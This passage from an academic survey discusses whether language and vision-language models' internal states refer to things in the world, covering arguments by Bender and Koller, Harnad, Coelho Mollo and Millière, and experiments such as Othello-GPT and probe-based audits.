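Harnad objected that a system that only produces names has nothing that functions as "this". A position ID comes closer, because it can pick out one object among several and combine with any colour or shape. But it picks out an object by its place, whereas the symbols in an infant's tracking system stay with a toy when it moves. Because these experiments used still pictures, they don't show whether a model could keep track of the same object as it moves.

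The pointers come mainly from the part of the model that processes images. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) exchanged activations between pictures of three objects in a row or column. Exchanging only the patches that showed two coloured squares did not reliably change which square the model picked. When the researchers also exchanged the strips of empty background around the squares, the answer switched. Much of the model's representation of an object's position therefore lies outside the patches that show the object.

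Cui and colleagues then removed position information from both the squares and the background. The models did much worse but still beat chance, because the language part rebuilt some of the order in its middle layers. In natural photographs, strengthening the original signal corrected 54.5% of one small model's mistakes about left, right, above and below, while random changes corrected 13.1%. The researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each photograph, which inflates both figures, but strengthening the signal still helped when they chose the strength in advance using other photographs.

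#### Errors from shared features

Pointers fail more often when objects resemble one another. In the earlier version of their paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb tested grids of sixteen objects. The model identified the missing object 79% of the time when the objects had varied colours and shapes, but 59% when they shared a few of each. Its representation of position was also weaker for the similar objects. Replacing that representation with an average from the varied grids raised accuracy on the similar ones to 70%.

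*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) traces such errors to the way models represent combinations of features. A model could use an unrelated pattern for each combination, so that its patterns for a green T and a green L had nothing in common, or it could build both from a shared pattern for green. In the model studied, the similarities between patterns fitted the second arrangement much better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.63 for the first. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that were green or were Ts.

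Binding errors arise partly because a model reuses the same patterns for different objects. Shared patterns for colours and shapes allow the recombination that Evans required, so a model that has learned to represent a green T and a red L can also represent a red T. They also make objects that share a feature easy to confuse. A model with a separate pattern for every combination would avoid this confusion, but it would have to learn the red T from scratch.

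People reduce these errors by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of a model to do something similar, listing the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering, and another version to answer directly. Both learned to count up to ten objects, but when the pictures contained 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero while the listing version still did well. In a search task, both versions trained on pictures with at most one target. The direct version then did poorly on pictures with many targets, although extra targets should have made the search easier. It had evidently learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to search.

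In another model that had already learned to point, the researchers found attention heads that moved from object to object in step with the written coordinates. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one, the model skipped ahead and continued from there. This routine resembles a child's counting and, unlike answering directly, it generalised to larger numbers. On real photographs, both methods struggled even with the numbers used in training. The models also had more help than a child who must find the objects alone, because the training answers gave the coordinates of every object.

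## Whether content about the world requires images or a body

The language model that Wu and colleagues trained with photographs could link a word to an object only because a vision network had already learned from images. But many language models learn mainly or entirely from text. Some philosophers think nothing in such a model could be about a book or a dog, while others think text is enough to connect a model to the world.

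### The case against text alone

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of the sceptical argument in 2020. They used "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on paper, pixels or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that learns from text receives only form, so they concluded that it could not learn meaning even in principle.

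Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and write the replies itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered coconuts or catapults.

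This prediction has not held up for language models, which answer such questions sensibly. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the islanders never notice the octopus. Its messages still seem to have only the meaning the islanders give them, and no improvement in its performance could change that. But the revised story no longer makes a prediction, so the argument depends entirely on this intuition.

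Harnad reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's intentions. In *Vector Grounding?*, he rejects the suggestion that language models learn about the world as blind people learn about colour, from what others tell them. He argues that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in what they can touch, hear and do, whereas a model that has only text has no such words to start from. He still held in *Language writ large* (2025) that language models completely lack this kind of grounding, and suggested that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in human language at large scale.

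### Words that already refer

People wrote most text to talk about things, so it is not mere form, as random marks would be. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that people had already used the words in a model's training data to refer to things, and that the model's own words can continue that history of reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes their argument and a stronger version that Steffen Koch published in 2025.

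Koch uses Saul Kripke's account of names to argue that a language model can inherit reference through a chain of speakers, at least for proper names and some general terms. Many people have heard only that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him, though Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. Kripke pointed out that these people are still talking about Peano, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him.

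If this is right, a model's sentences can be about Peano even if it has never met him and has no accurate information about him. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. It is controversial whether a language model intends anything, but its training might play the same role as this intention, since it penalises the model for using names differently from the people who wrote the text.

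The bigger limitation is that this reply concerns public words. The activation pattern that occurs whenever a model processes "Peano" is not a word, and no speaker passed it on. The word could refer to Peano in the model's output even if nothing inside the model did. A theory of how concepts get their content must also explain how internal states get theirs.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer such an account, using their two conditions for referential grounding. For the causal-informational condition, they point out that the world shapes the patterns in text. For example, stories tend to mention events in the order they happened, and words often appear together because the things they refer to are connected. A model that learns these patterns is therefore indirectly connected to those things.

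The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If most web pages on the subject said that people use only ten per cent of their brains, pretraining would reward the model for repeating this false claim.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers only by factual accuracy. The model would then do better by denying the claim about brains. Training would preserve some internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers, so those states would have the function of carrying that information.

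They argue more cautiously that pretraining alone can sometimes have the same result. Each situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. This is most plausible for something like a board game, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next. Ordinary text has few such rules and mixes facts with fiction, jokes and mistakes, so they claim only that pretraining may be enough in limited domains.

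#### Whether fine-tuning can make the difference

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether their states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states have meaning, and that many simple organisms have states with content.

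That answers Grindrod, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose a pretrained model has a state that distinguishes French cities from German ones, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. On their account, the state might be about nothing before fine-tuning and about French cities afterwards. Biologists also say that an old trait can gain a new function when selection starts to preserve it for a new reason, which makes this less strange. But the account requires fine-tuning to have preserved the state because it was accurate, and it is hard to see how that could have happened if none of the judges' questions had anything to do with European cities.

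Cojocariu thinks the argument also overlooks that the model receives only a number from the judge. The judge compares a piece of text with what he or she believes, and the number makes similar text more or less likely. So the judge is connected to the world, but the model is selected to satisfy the judge. If the judges share a false belief, fine-tuning will reward the model for agreeing with them.

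This is the problem of the cows and the grass again, because what is true and what the judges believe nearly always go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' approval helps to explain the model's success only because the judges' beliefs are usually true. The reply is stronger when judges check a measurement or a reliable source than when they rely on memory. Some training doesn't use judges. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But that feedback mostly selects for states about programs, and would do little to determine the content of "dog".

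### Images and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives images might learn only patterns among pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't automatically provide grounding either. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break instructions into simple actions that the robot could perform, but the robot's successes and failures did not change the language model.

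The claim that images and bodies are insufficient for content about the world is convincing. The invented cow classifier had been given 10,000 photographs, and it was still unclear whether its hidden state was about cows. The claim that images and bodies are unnecessary is more doubtful because it depends on the argument from fine-tuning.

Harnad agrees that attaching a camera isn't enough, but he thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot would "have a shot at it". The robot would have to learn to recognise and handle the referents of enough words, and perform at close to a human level. For Harnad, a system's words are grounded by what it can do, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a suitable history. They would disagree about a robot whose parts had learned separately but which, once assembled, could learn to recognise and pick up anything it could name. Harnad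 might accept that its words were grounded, but Coelho Mollo and Millière would first ask whether training had ever changed the language model in response to the robot's success.

In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting robots are now those whose training links perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models learn from images, language, recorded movements, task descriptions and signals about the position of the robot's own body. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training preserves at least some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

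Whether this is right depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a robot learns to put cups on a shelf by imitating recorded movements. Its feedback measures how closely it matches the recording, not whether the cup reaches the shelf. If most of the recordings show successful attempts, success influences what the robot learns, but only indirectly, as truth influences a model that learns from text. A robot that practises on its own and gets a reward only when a sensor detects a cup on the shelf is a much better candidate for having content about the world. Its states would have been useful because of where the cup was, without a person having to judge the result.

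Even this robot would directly ground only a few words, such as "cup" and "shelf". To talk about uranium or democracy, it would still have to rely on what people have written, as most people do.

### Reference as a pattern of use

Rhee accepts that text can connect a model to the world but thinks the debate relies on too simple a view of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe representations as "hooking onto" things, which suggests a single link between a word and an object. Rhee points out that nobody can inspect such a link in another person's mind. People judge that someone is talking about Paris because the person can distinguish it from other cities, draw the right conclusions, accept corrections and stay on the subject.

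Rhee calls this structured set of abilities a referential profile. Different people can have different profiles for the same thing. In a physics lesson, one student may picture a diagram while another follows the algebra, yet both can answer questions about the same quantities. Context also determines which part of a profile matters. The appropriate continuations of "Paris" differ between a sentence about capitals, a sentence about the Louvre and a sentence about Texas. Rhee thinks a language model may have a derivative kind of reference, in which training has turned traces of these human practices into relations among its weights and activations.

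A language model starts with the same list of numbers for "Paris" in every sentence, and each layer then changes it based on the surrounding words. The final pattern is therefore a better candidate for representing the French capital than the initial list.

But a profile doesn't determine whether it is about anything real. People can describe Sherlock Holmes, distinguish him from other detectives, draw conclusions about him and correct each other's mistakes. His profile is as rich as those of many real people, but he never existed. Part of the difference between Holmes and Napoleon is that the use of "Napoleon" goes back to a real man. Rhee agrees that human practice is the source of a model's reference, so the account works best as an addition to the causal theories, with the profile explaining how a speaker or a model uses the connection between word and man that those theories explain.

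### Grounding as something organisms achieve

Cojocariu denies that grounding is a property of representations. A cat that hunts a mouse keeps track of the mouse's position and speed, and its whole body is ready to respond. Cojocariu calls this connection "basic grounding" and says it involves no content that could be true or false. A child has already formed such a connection through many encounters with cats before learning the word "cat". The child then coordinates the word with those experiences, and Cojocariu thinks reference consists in this coordination.

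On this view, a language model has learned how people use words but has no experiences to coordinate them with. Cojocariu compares the model to a computer-generated picture of a cat, which may look just like a photograph even though no cat was ever in front of a camera. Even a real photograph, he says, preserves the structure of a scene without referring to the cat.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, where gravity is about 0.38 of Earth's and going outside without protection is deadly. The settlers soon use words like "heavy" and "outside" differently, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it learns from text the settlers have written. He concludes that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself. A frog's fly detector, by contrast, stops responding when the fly is gone.

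Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good reply to the photograph example. A photograph carries information but doesn't use it to do anything, and no process has selected parts of the photograph for being useful. It therefore fails their selection condition, which some states of a language model may meet.

The model's advice to step outside on Mars is dangerous because it is about going outside, so the example seems to show a model that is wrong about Mars, not one that refers to nothing. A person who had learned about Mars only from bad novels might give the same advice. The model could avoid the mistake without further training if someone told it where it was or connected it to the settlers' pressure sensors. People can think about Napoleon even though he is dead and nothing in their brains can track him as a frog's brain tracks a fly, so reference can't always require that kind of live connection.

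Cojocariu could answer that people have such a connection to many other things, which allows them to think about Napoleon. This answer is close to Harnad's position and is the strongest part of Cojocariu's case, but it doesn't show that only experience could provide the connection. If grounding is defined as something an organism feels, a network that isn't conscious can't have it, but the network's states might still be correct or incorrect about the world. Cojocariu's view also has difficulty accounting for animals and infants. If an infant's state had no content, it is hard to say how the infant could be mistaken about the number of crackers in a bucket.

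### Similar geometry in text and images

Another argument for text comes from comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that models of text, images and sound arrange the same things in similar ways, and that similar arrangements appear in recordings of brain activity. If a text model's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together and far from its vector for "truck", an image model's vectors for pictures of these things tend to be arranged the same way.

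The most striking evidence comes from matching words with images without any examples of which belong together. Suppose an image model has sorted pictures into n groups, and a text model has vectors for n words. Let Aᵢⱼ be the similarity between groups i and j, and Bₖₗ the similarity between words k and l. The task is to find the assignment π of words to groups that gives the highest value of:

Σ Aᵢⱼ B_π(i)π(j)

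Ten groups have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible assignments. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Schnaus and colleagues found the correct assignment for all ten classes in the best case. Schnaus and colleagues also used the method to build an image classifier, which correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-class test, compared with 10% for guessing.

Matching words with images gets easier when a learner already knows some of the words. Aho and colleagues simulated early word learning with a learner that had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with familiar ones. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew about 21 concepts and about 90% of the time when it knew 83. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

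Ramidi and Scharp adopt the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's explanation of why text and images contain similar patterns. People describing a hike tend to mention mountains, trails and camping together because they come across them together, and photographs show them together for the same reason. The patterns in text and photographs therefore reflect patterns in the world as people experience it. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that having the right patterns, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires. They add that Bender and Koller's octopus could use a camera to work out what the islanders' words refer to, by finding the assignment of words to things that best fits its images.

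They also caution that many models use similar mathematical methods, which may impose a similar structure on different data. All the data also comes from human life on Earth, so the shared structure may reflect human interests. They reject the stronger claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, that the models are converging on the fundamental structure of reality. For example, they point out that "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in models of English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons have a similar place in image models, although dragons don't exist.

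This example also counts against using alignment as a test of reference, because a word and a set of pictures can match perfectly even if nothing in the world exists for either to refer to.

#### Why structure does not fix reference

Søgaard proposed that a system could ground its words by mapping them to the vectors of an image model. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz objects that the methods used to align the vectors introduce "semantic contamination". He also argues that having the same structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the system lacks the historical and normative relations to things that representation requires.

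Contamination is clearly a problem if people supply word-picture pairs to start the process, because the system then relies on their knowledge of what the words mean. Schnaus and colleagues avoided this by using no pairs, but someone still had to choose ten words that matched the ten kinds of picture.

The objection about structure is an old one. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a relation R holds among some words. Take any other collection with the same number of members, such as a drawer of teaspoons, and pair each word w with a spoon f(w). Then define a relation S among the spoons:

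S(f(w), f(v)) holds exactly when R(w, v) holds

The spoons now have the same structure as the words. So unless something limits which relations count, knowing that a collection has a certain structure lets us infer only how many members it has.

The simplest form of Newman's objection doesn't apply to the matching experiments, because S is an artificial relation, while the image model's similarities come from what the pictures look like. But a natural relation may still leave several assignments equally good. Suppose cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.8, as do cars and trucks, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Of the 24 ways to assign the four words to the four groups of pictures, eight fit perfectly, including one that assigns "trucks" to the cats and "cars" to the dogs. If all six similarities were different, only one assignment would fit. Larger sets of concepts usually have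 fewer such ties, which may be why Roads and Love found that matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows.

Even a unique fit wouldn't be enough to determine what a representation is about. If two towns had identical street plans, a map of one would fit the other perfectly, but it would still be a map of the town the mapmaker surveyed. Ramidi and Scharp can accept this because they require the patterns to have the right causes. But then the causes determine what the vectors are about, and the similar geometry is mainly evidence that text and images have causes in common. Their account also needs to explain what makes a representation wrong, since false sentences contribute to the patterns in text as much as true ones do.

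### Which features of human concepts text recovers

Text might leave out part of what people know, regardless of what fixes reference. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposed comparing the concepts of text-only models with those of grounded models, arguing that there is little reason to think grounding matters if they don't measurably differ.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated properties such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they associate a word with each of the senses and with actions of different parts of the body.

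The models resembled people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. This suggests that images provided information specific to vision, since more training of any kind might have helped with other features too.

The result doesn't show that text lacks the missing information. Researchers usually obtain such ratings by asking a model for a number, so a low score may mean only that the model is bad at giving ratings. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert found that fine-tuning on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' answers. The models may already have had the relevant information, or may have learned it from the ratings. Text also seems to capture a good deal about how people group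 objects. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues, who used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects and found that a language model's choices and people's choices had strongly similar structures.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) think that comparisons like Xu and colleagues' can help distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and actions. These comparisons are less informative about reference. Someone blind from birth may rate the visual features of "red" differently from a sighted person, but both can talk about the same colour. A text model may likewise have an incomplete concept of a hammer that is still about hammers.

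### Text-trained models and placeholders

The matching experiments suggest a comparison with Carey's placeholders. A child knows where "seven" comes in the list of number words before knowing which sets it applies to. Similarly, a model trained only on text learns a great deal about how "cow" relates to "milk", "grass" and "horse", and training on images might then give these words their meaning. This is an inference from Carey's theory, which is about people.

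Cojocariu argues that learners must first have experiences, then label them, and only then use the words in general statements, and that this order can't be reversed. But it can be reversed for individual words, since children recite "seven" years before they can count out seven toys. Pepperberg's parrot also learned that 8 was bigger than 7 before it used either numeral for a set of objects.

But both the child and the parrot already had other number words that applied to sets of objects. In a model trained only on text, every word would be a placeholder, and the model would have no grounded words to interpret them with. Images would therefore have to start the process as well as complete it, perhaps by grounding something like Harnad's set of 1,000 words, which could then be used to define the others. The vision network's own states would also have to be about objects, or the words would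 only be connected to more uninterpreted vectors.

The comparison also fails if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about fine-tuning. In a model tuned for accuracy, words would already be connected to internal states about the world, and images would add detail to concepts that had content without them.

Finally, interpreting a placeholder changes what a child can do with it. A child who learns what "seven" means can count out seven toys and reason about the result. Engineers can connect images to a language model by training only a small component that converts image vectors into a form the model accepts, leaving the model unchanged. The system can then name what is in a picture, but the language model has not reorganised its concepts as a child does in Carey's account. Training the language model on images and text together could lead it to do so, but better descriptions of pictures alone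 would not show that it had.

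## Tests that could show grounding

Even if a model describes pictures correctly, it may not have connected its concepts with the things in them, so researchers also study its internal states. They use probes to read information from the activations, and they use interventions to see what happens when the activations change.

### Probes

To train a probe, researchers need inputs for which they already know the answer. Suppose they want to know whether a network represents the colour of a traffic light. They run thousands of labelled photographs through it and record the activations x of one layer for each photograph, without changing the network's own weights. A linear probe multiplies these activations by a matrix W to get a score for each possible colour:

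scores = Wx

An algorithm adjusts W until the correct colour usually gets the highest score, and the researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new photographs. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the colour. This is unsurprising, because the photograph contained that information too, and no layer can carry more information about the light than the network's input does. If the probe is linear, high accuracy also shows that the information is in a usable form. Baker and colleagues contrast this with the signals leaving the retina, which carry information about which objects a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing.

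A high score can still be misleading. A powerful nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself, and networks with random weights often keep enough information for a probe to do well. Simple features of the input may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, which the researcher chooses, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the whole input. A probe with score s recovers this share of the difference:

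U = (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested a well-known claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. When the statements compared two numbers, a predictor that used only their wording could tell which were true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on them was weak evidence for the claim. But probes trained on those statements also reached 0.97 on statements about Spanish and English translations, where the wording predictor did no better than chance. This second result is much better evidence that the models represent something about truth.

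Even when a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information, so Baker and colleagues distinguish usable representations from used ones. Training might produce a readable state as a by-product of one that the network does use. A probe can't distinguish between the two because it only reads the activations.

### The Othello experiment

The best-known experiment that combines probes with interventions used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current position.

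In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square that starts empty. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are neighbours.

Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the model's rate of illegal top predictions from 93.29% to 0.01%. The researchers also trained a model on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games could not explain the result.

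#### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, only a little better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes, rather than the model, computed the state of the board. These probes' poor results on the random network are some evidence against this, but not conclusive, because the moves may have been harder to recover from that network's activations.

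The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They took a position, chose one disc and worked out which moves would be legal if that disc were the other colour. Next they adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the difference between the probe's output and the altered board, and α sets the step size. If the altered board allowed five moves, the researchers compared them with the model's five most likely predictions, then counted the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them.

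The model made an average of 2.68 errors relative to the altered board without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers chose boards that no legal game could produce, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially good evidence because the model had never encountered a game that led to such a board, so it must have had a general way of getting from the state of the board to the legal moves.

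Li and colleagues had to change five layers to get these results. When they changed only one, the next layer partly restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that several layers may build the representation gradually while other layers already use it, so researchers can read the representation from one layer but may have to change several to control it.

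#### What later work corrected

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way.

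The researchers could now alter a disc by adding a fixed direction to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they emptied a square. A fixed direction gives researchers less freedom than adjusting the activations separately for each position, so these results are harder to explain as an accident of the method.

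Garg's floor supports the correction. A predictor that knew who had placed each disc, but ignored all later colour changes, was right about 80% of squares. The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is 1. The original kind of linear probe, for black and white, scored 0.74, which gives:

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

This probe therefore gave no evidence that the model kept track of colour changes. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99, 92% of the way from its floor to the ceiling. The researchers had at first failed to find a linear representation because they described the board as a spectator would. This is a mild example of a representation whose content differs from the human concept researchers were looking for.

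Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Near the end, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may work. Interventions on the board still changed the predictions in late positions, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors. This suggests the model used both the board and some shortcuts.

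Later studies found similar representations in other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear board representations appear even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

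The training data matters, however. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, and nonlinear probes could read more than 90% of squares from it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 test of a model trained on such games. The model would predict a move after one sequence but reject the same move after another sequence that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced were invalid. So even when researchers can read the board from a model, the model may not treat identical boards alike.

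Cao and colleagues showed that, in the original kind of model, linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move breaks. They left it to later work to test whether changing the probed activations would make the model break the rules.

The model trained on random games is a good case for the claim by Coelho Mollo and Millière that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough for referential grounding. The program that generated the games chose each move from the legal ones on the current board, so tracking the board helped the model predict the next move. But the model tracked the state of an abstract game with no physical discs. Training may also have favoured tracking the board only as far as the board determined which moves were legal.

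### Whether a network reuses what it has learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test relevant to this second possibility. If a model has learned the structure behind its data, that structure should guide how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. They called it an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read the model's activations. For Othello, they randomly assigned each possible board a value of 0 or 1, then fine-tuned the model on a few move sequences, each labelled with the value of the resulting board. They then looked at the model's answers for other sequences, and repeated the process with new random values.

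Boards that were not in the fine-tuning data have no correct value. But a model that relies on the board should give the same output for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and its outputs for different boards should often differ. The researchers scored each property, with 1 as the best score. Both scores are needed because a model that always output 0 would score 1 on the first property.

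| Transformer tested on Othello | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training on games | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training the transformer to predict moves did not help it treat identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. All the models Vafa and colleagues tested were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

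This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that a model used its board representation for the task it had learned. Vafa and colleagues tested whether models would use the board for something new. The models also differed, and some of theirs may have predicted legal moves less reliably than Othello-GPT, since the paper gives the share of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

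Reuse is the more demanding and more relevant test for concepts. Evans required that a component of one thought be available for other thoughts. If a network uses its representation of a game board only to choose the next move, that representation could be correct or incorrect about the board and still not meet this requirement.

#### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' most striking example comes from physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, which they had generated using Newton's laws. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force between each planet and its sun. The correct law is:

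F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. When the program worked from the predictions of a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

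A network can therefore predict a system very well without acquiring the representation a researcher expects, though it may still represent something else about the system. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them by a force, and a network could likewise predict the planets' positions accurately by fitting ellipses, without representing the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that details of the training caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated vectors. Even after training, the model represented only roughly which positions were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute the force.

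Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their transformers then learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited a transformer to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force. Over a short interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one before, so the limit pushed the network towards a local rule instead of a curve through the whole orbit. A failed inductive bias test is therefore evidence about one network and its training, and doesn't show what networks of that type can learn.

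### An audit of grounding claims

*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence into an audit. The auditor first specifies what each symbol should mean, how to measure errors and what counts as success. The audit produces separate findings instead of a single score.

Quigley and Maynard tried the audit on a small network that moves to places on a 10 × 10 plane. "Red" means the point (8, 8), "blue" means (2, 2), and each of the four compass directions means one step that way. A colour followed by a direction means the sum of the two, so "red north" means (8, 9). The network learned by trial and error, with a reward that grew as it got closer to the target and a bonus for ending within 0.5 units. It practised all six single words and six of the eight combinations. They withheld the other two, "blue east" and "red west", for testing.

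The weak form of the authenticity clause requires the mechanisms to be part of the system. The strong form also requires the system to have acquired them through its own learning or evolution. The network passed the strong form because it learned every component, including the last one, which turns its internal state into coordinates. A probe would fail both forms because it belongs to the researchers. Quigley and Maynard also audited word2vec, an older model that assigns a vector to each word. They had to combine the vectors into phrases themselves, so they didn't credit the model with combining words.

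The preservation clause concerns accuracy on single symbols. The network's largest error was 0.098, for "west", which it placed at (−1.077, −0.062) instead of (−1, 0).

Quigley and Maynard divide the next clause, faithfulness, into two parts, the first of which is accuracy on combinations. The network's error was below 0.08 on each of the six practised commands. On the withheld commands, its error was 0.318 for "blue east", which counts as a success, and 0.580 for "red west", which doesn't.

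The second part requires that a particular mechanism contributes to success now and that training kept it because of that contribution. Here, the mechanism is the one that processes any word after the first. When Quigley and Maynard switched it off, "red north" took the network to its position for "red", and all seven commands that had succeeded now failed. The success rate fell from 7/8 to 0, an effect of 0.875, compared with the minimum of 0.10 they had set. This test does little to distinguish between methods of combining two words, because ignoring the second word would ruin almost any of them.

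The robustness clause concerns how much the meaning changes after a small disturbance. When the researchers changed the internal state by 0.5 in random directions, the network's answer moved by an average of 0.095. In the worst direction, it could move by 0.840, enough to turn any correct answer into a failure. Testing only random changes would have made the network look much more stable than it was.

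#### The combination that should have worked

The composition clause also has two parts, accuracy on withheld combinations and agreement with the rule for combining words. "Red west" shows why they are separate:

| | Position | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (7, 8) | 0 |
| Sum of the network's own "red" and "west" | (6.957, 7.893) | 0.115 |
| Network's answer to "red west" | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

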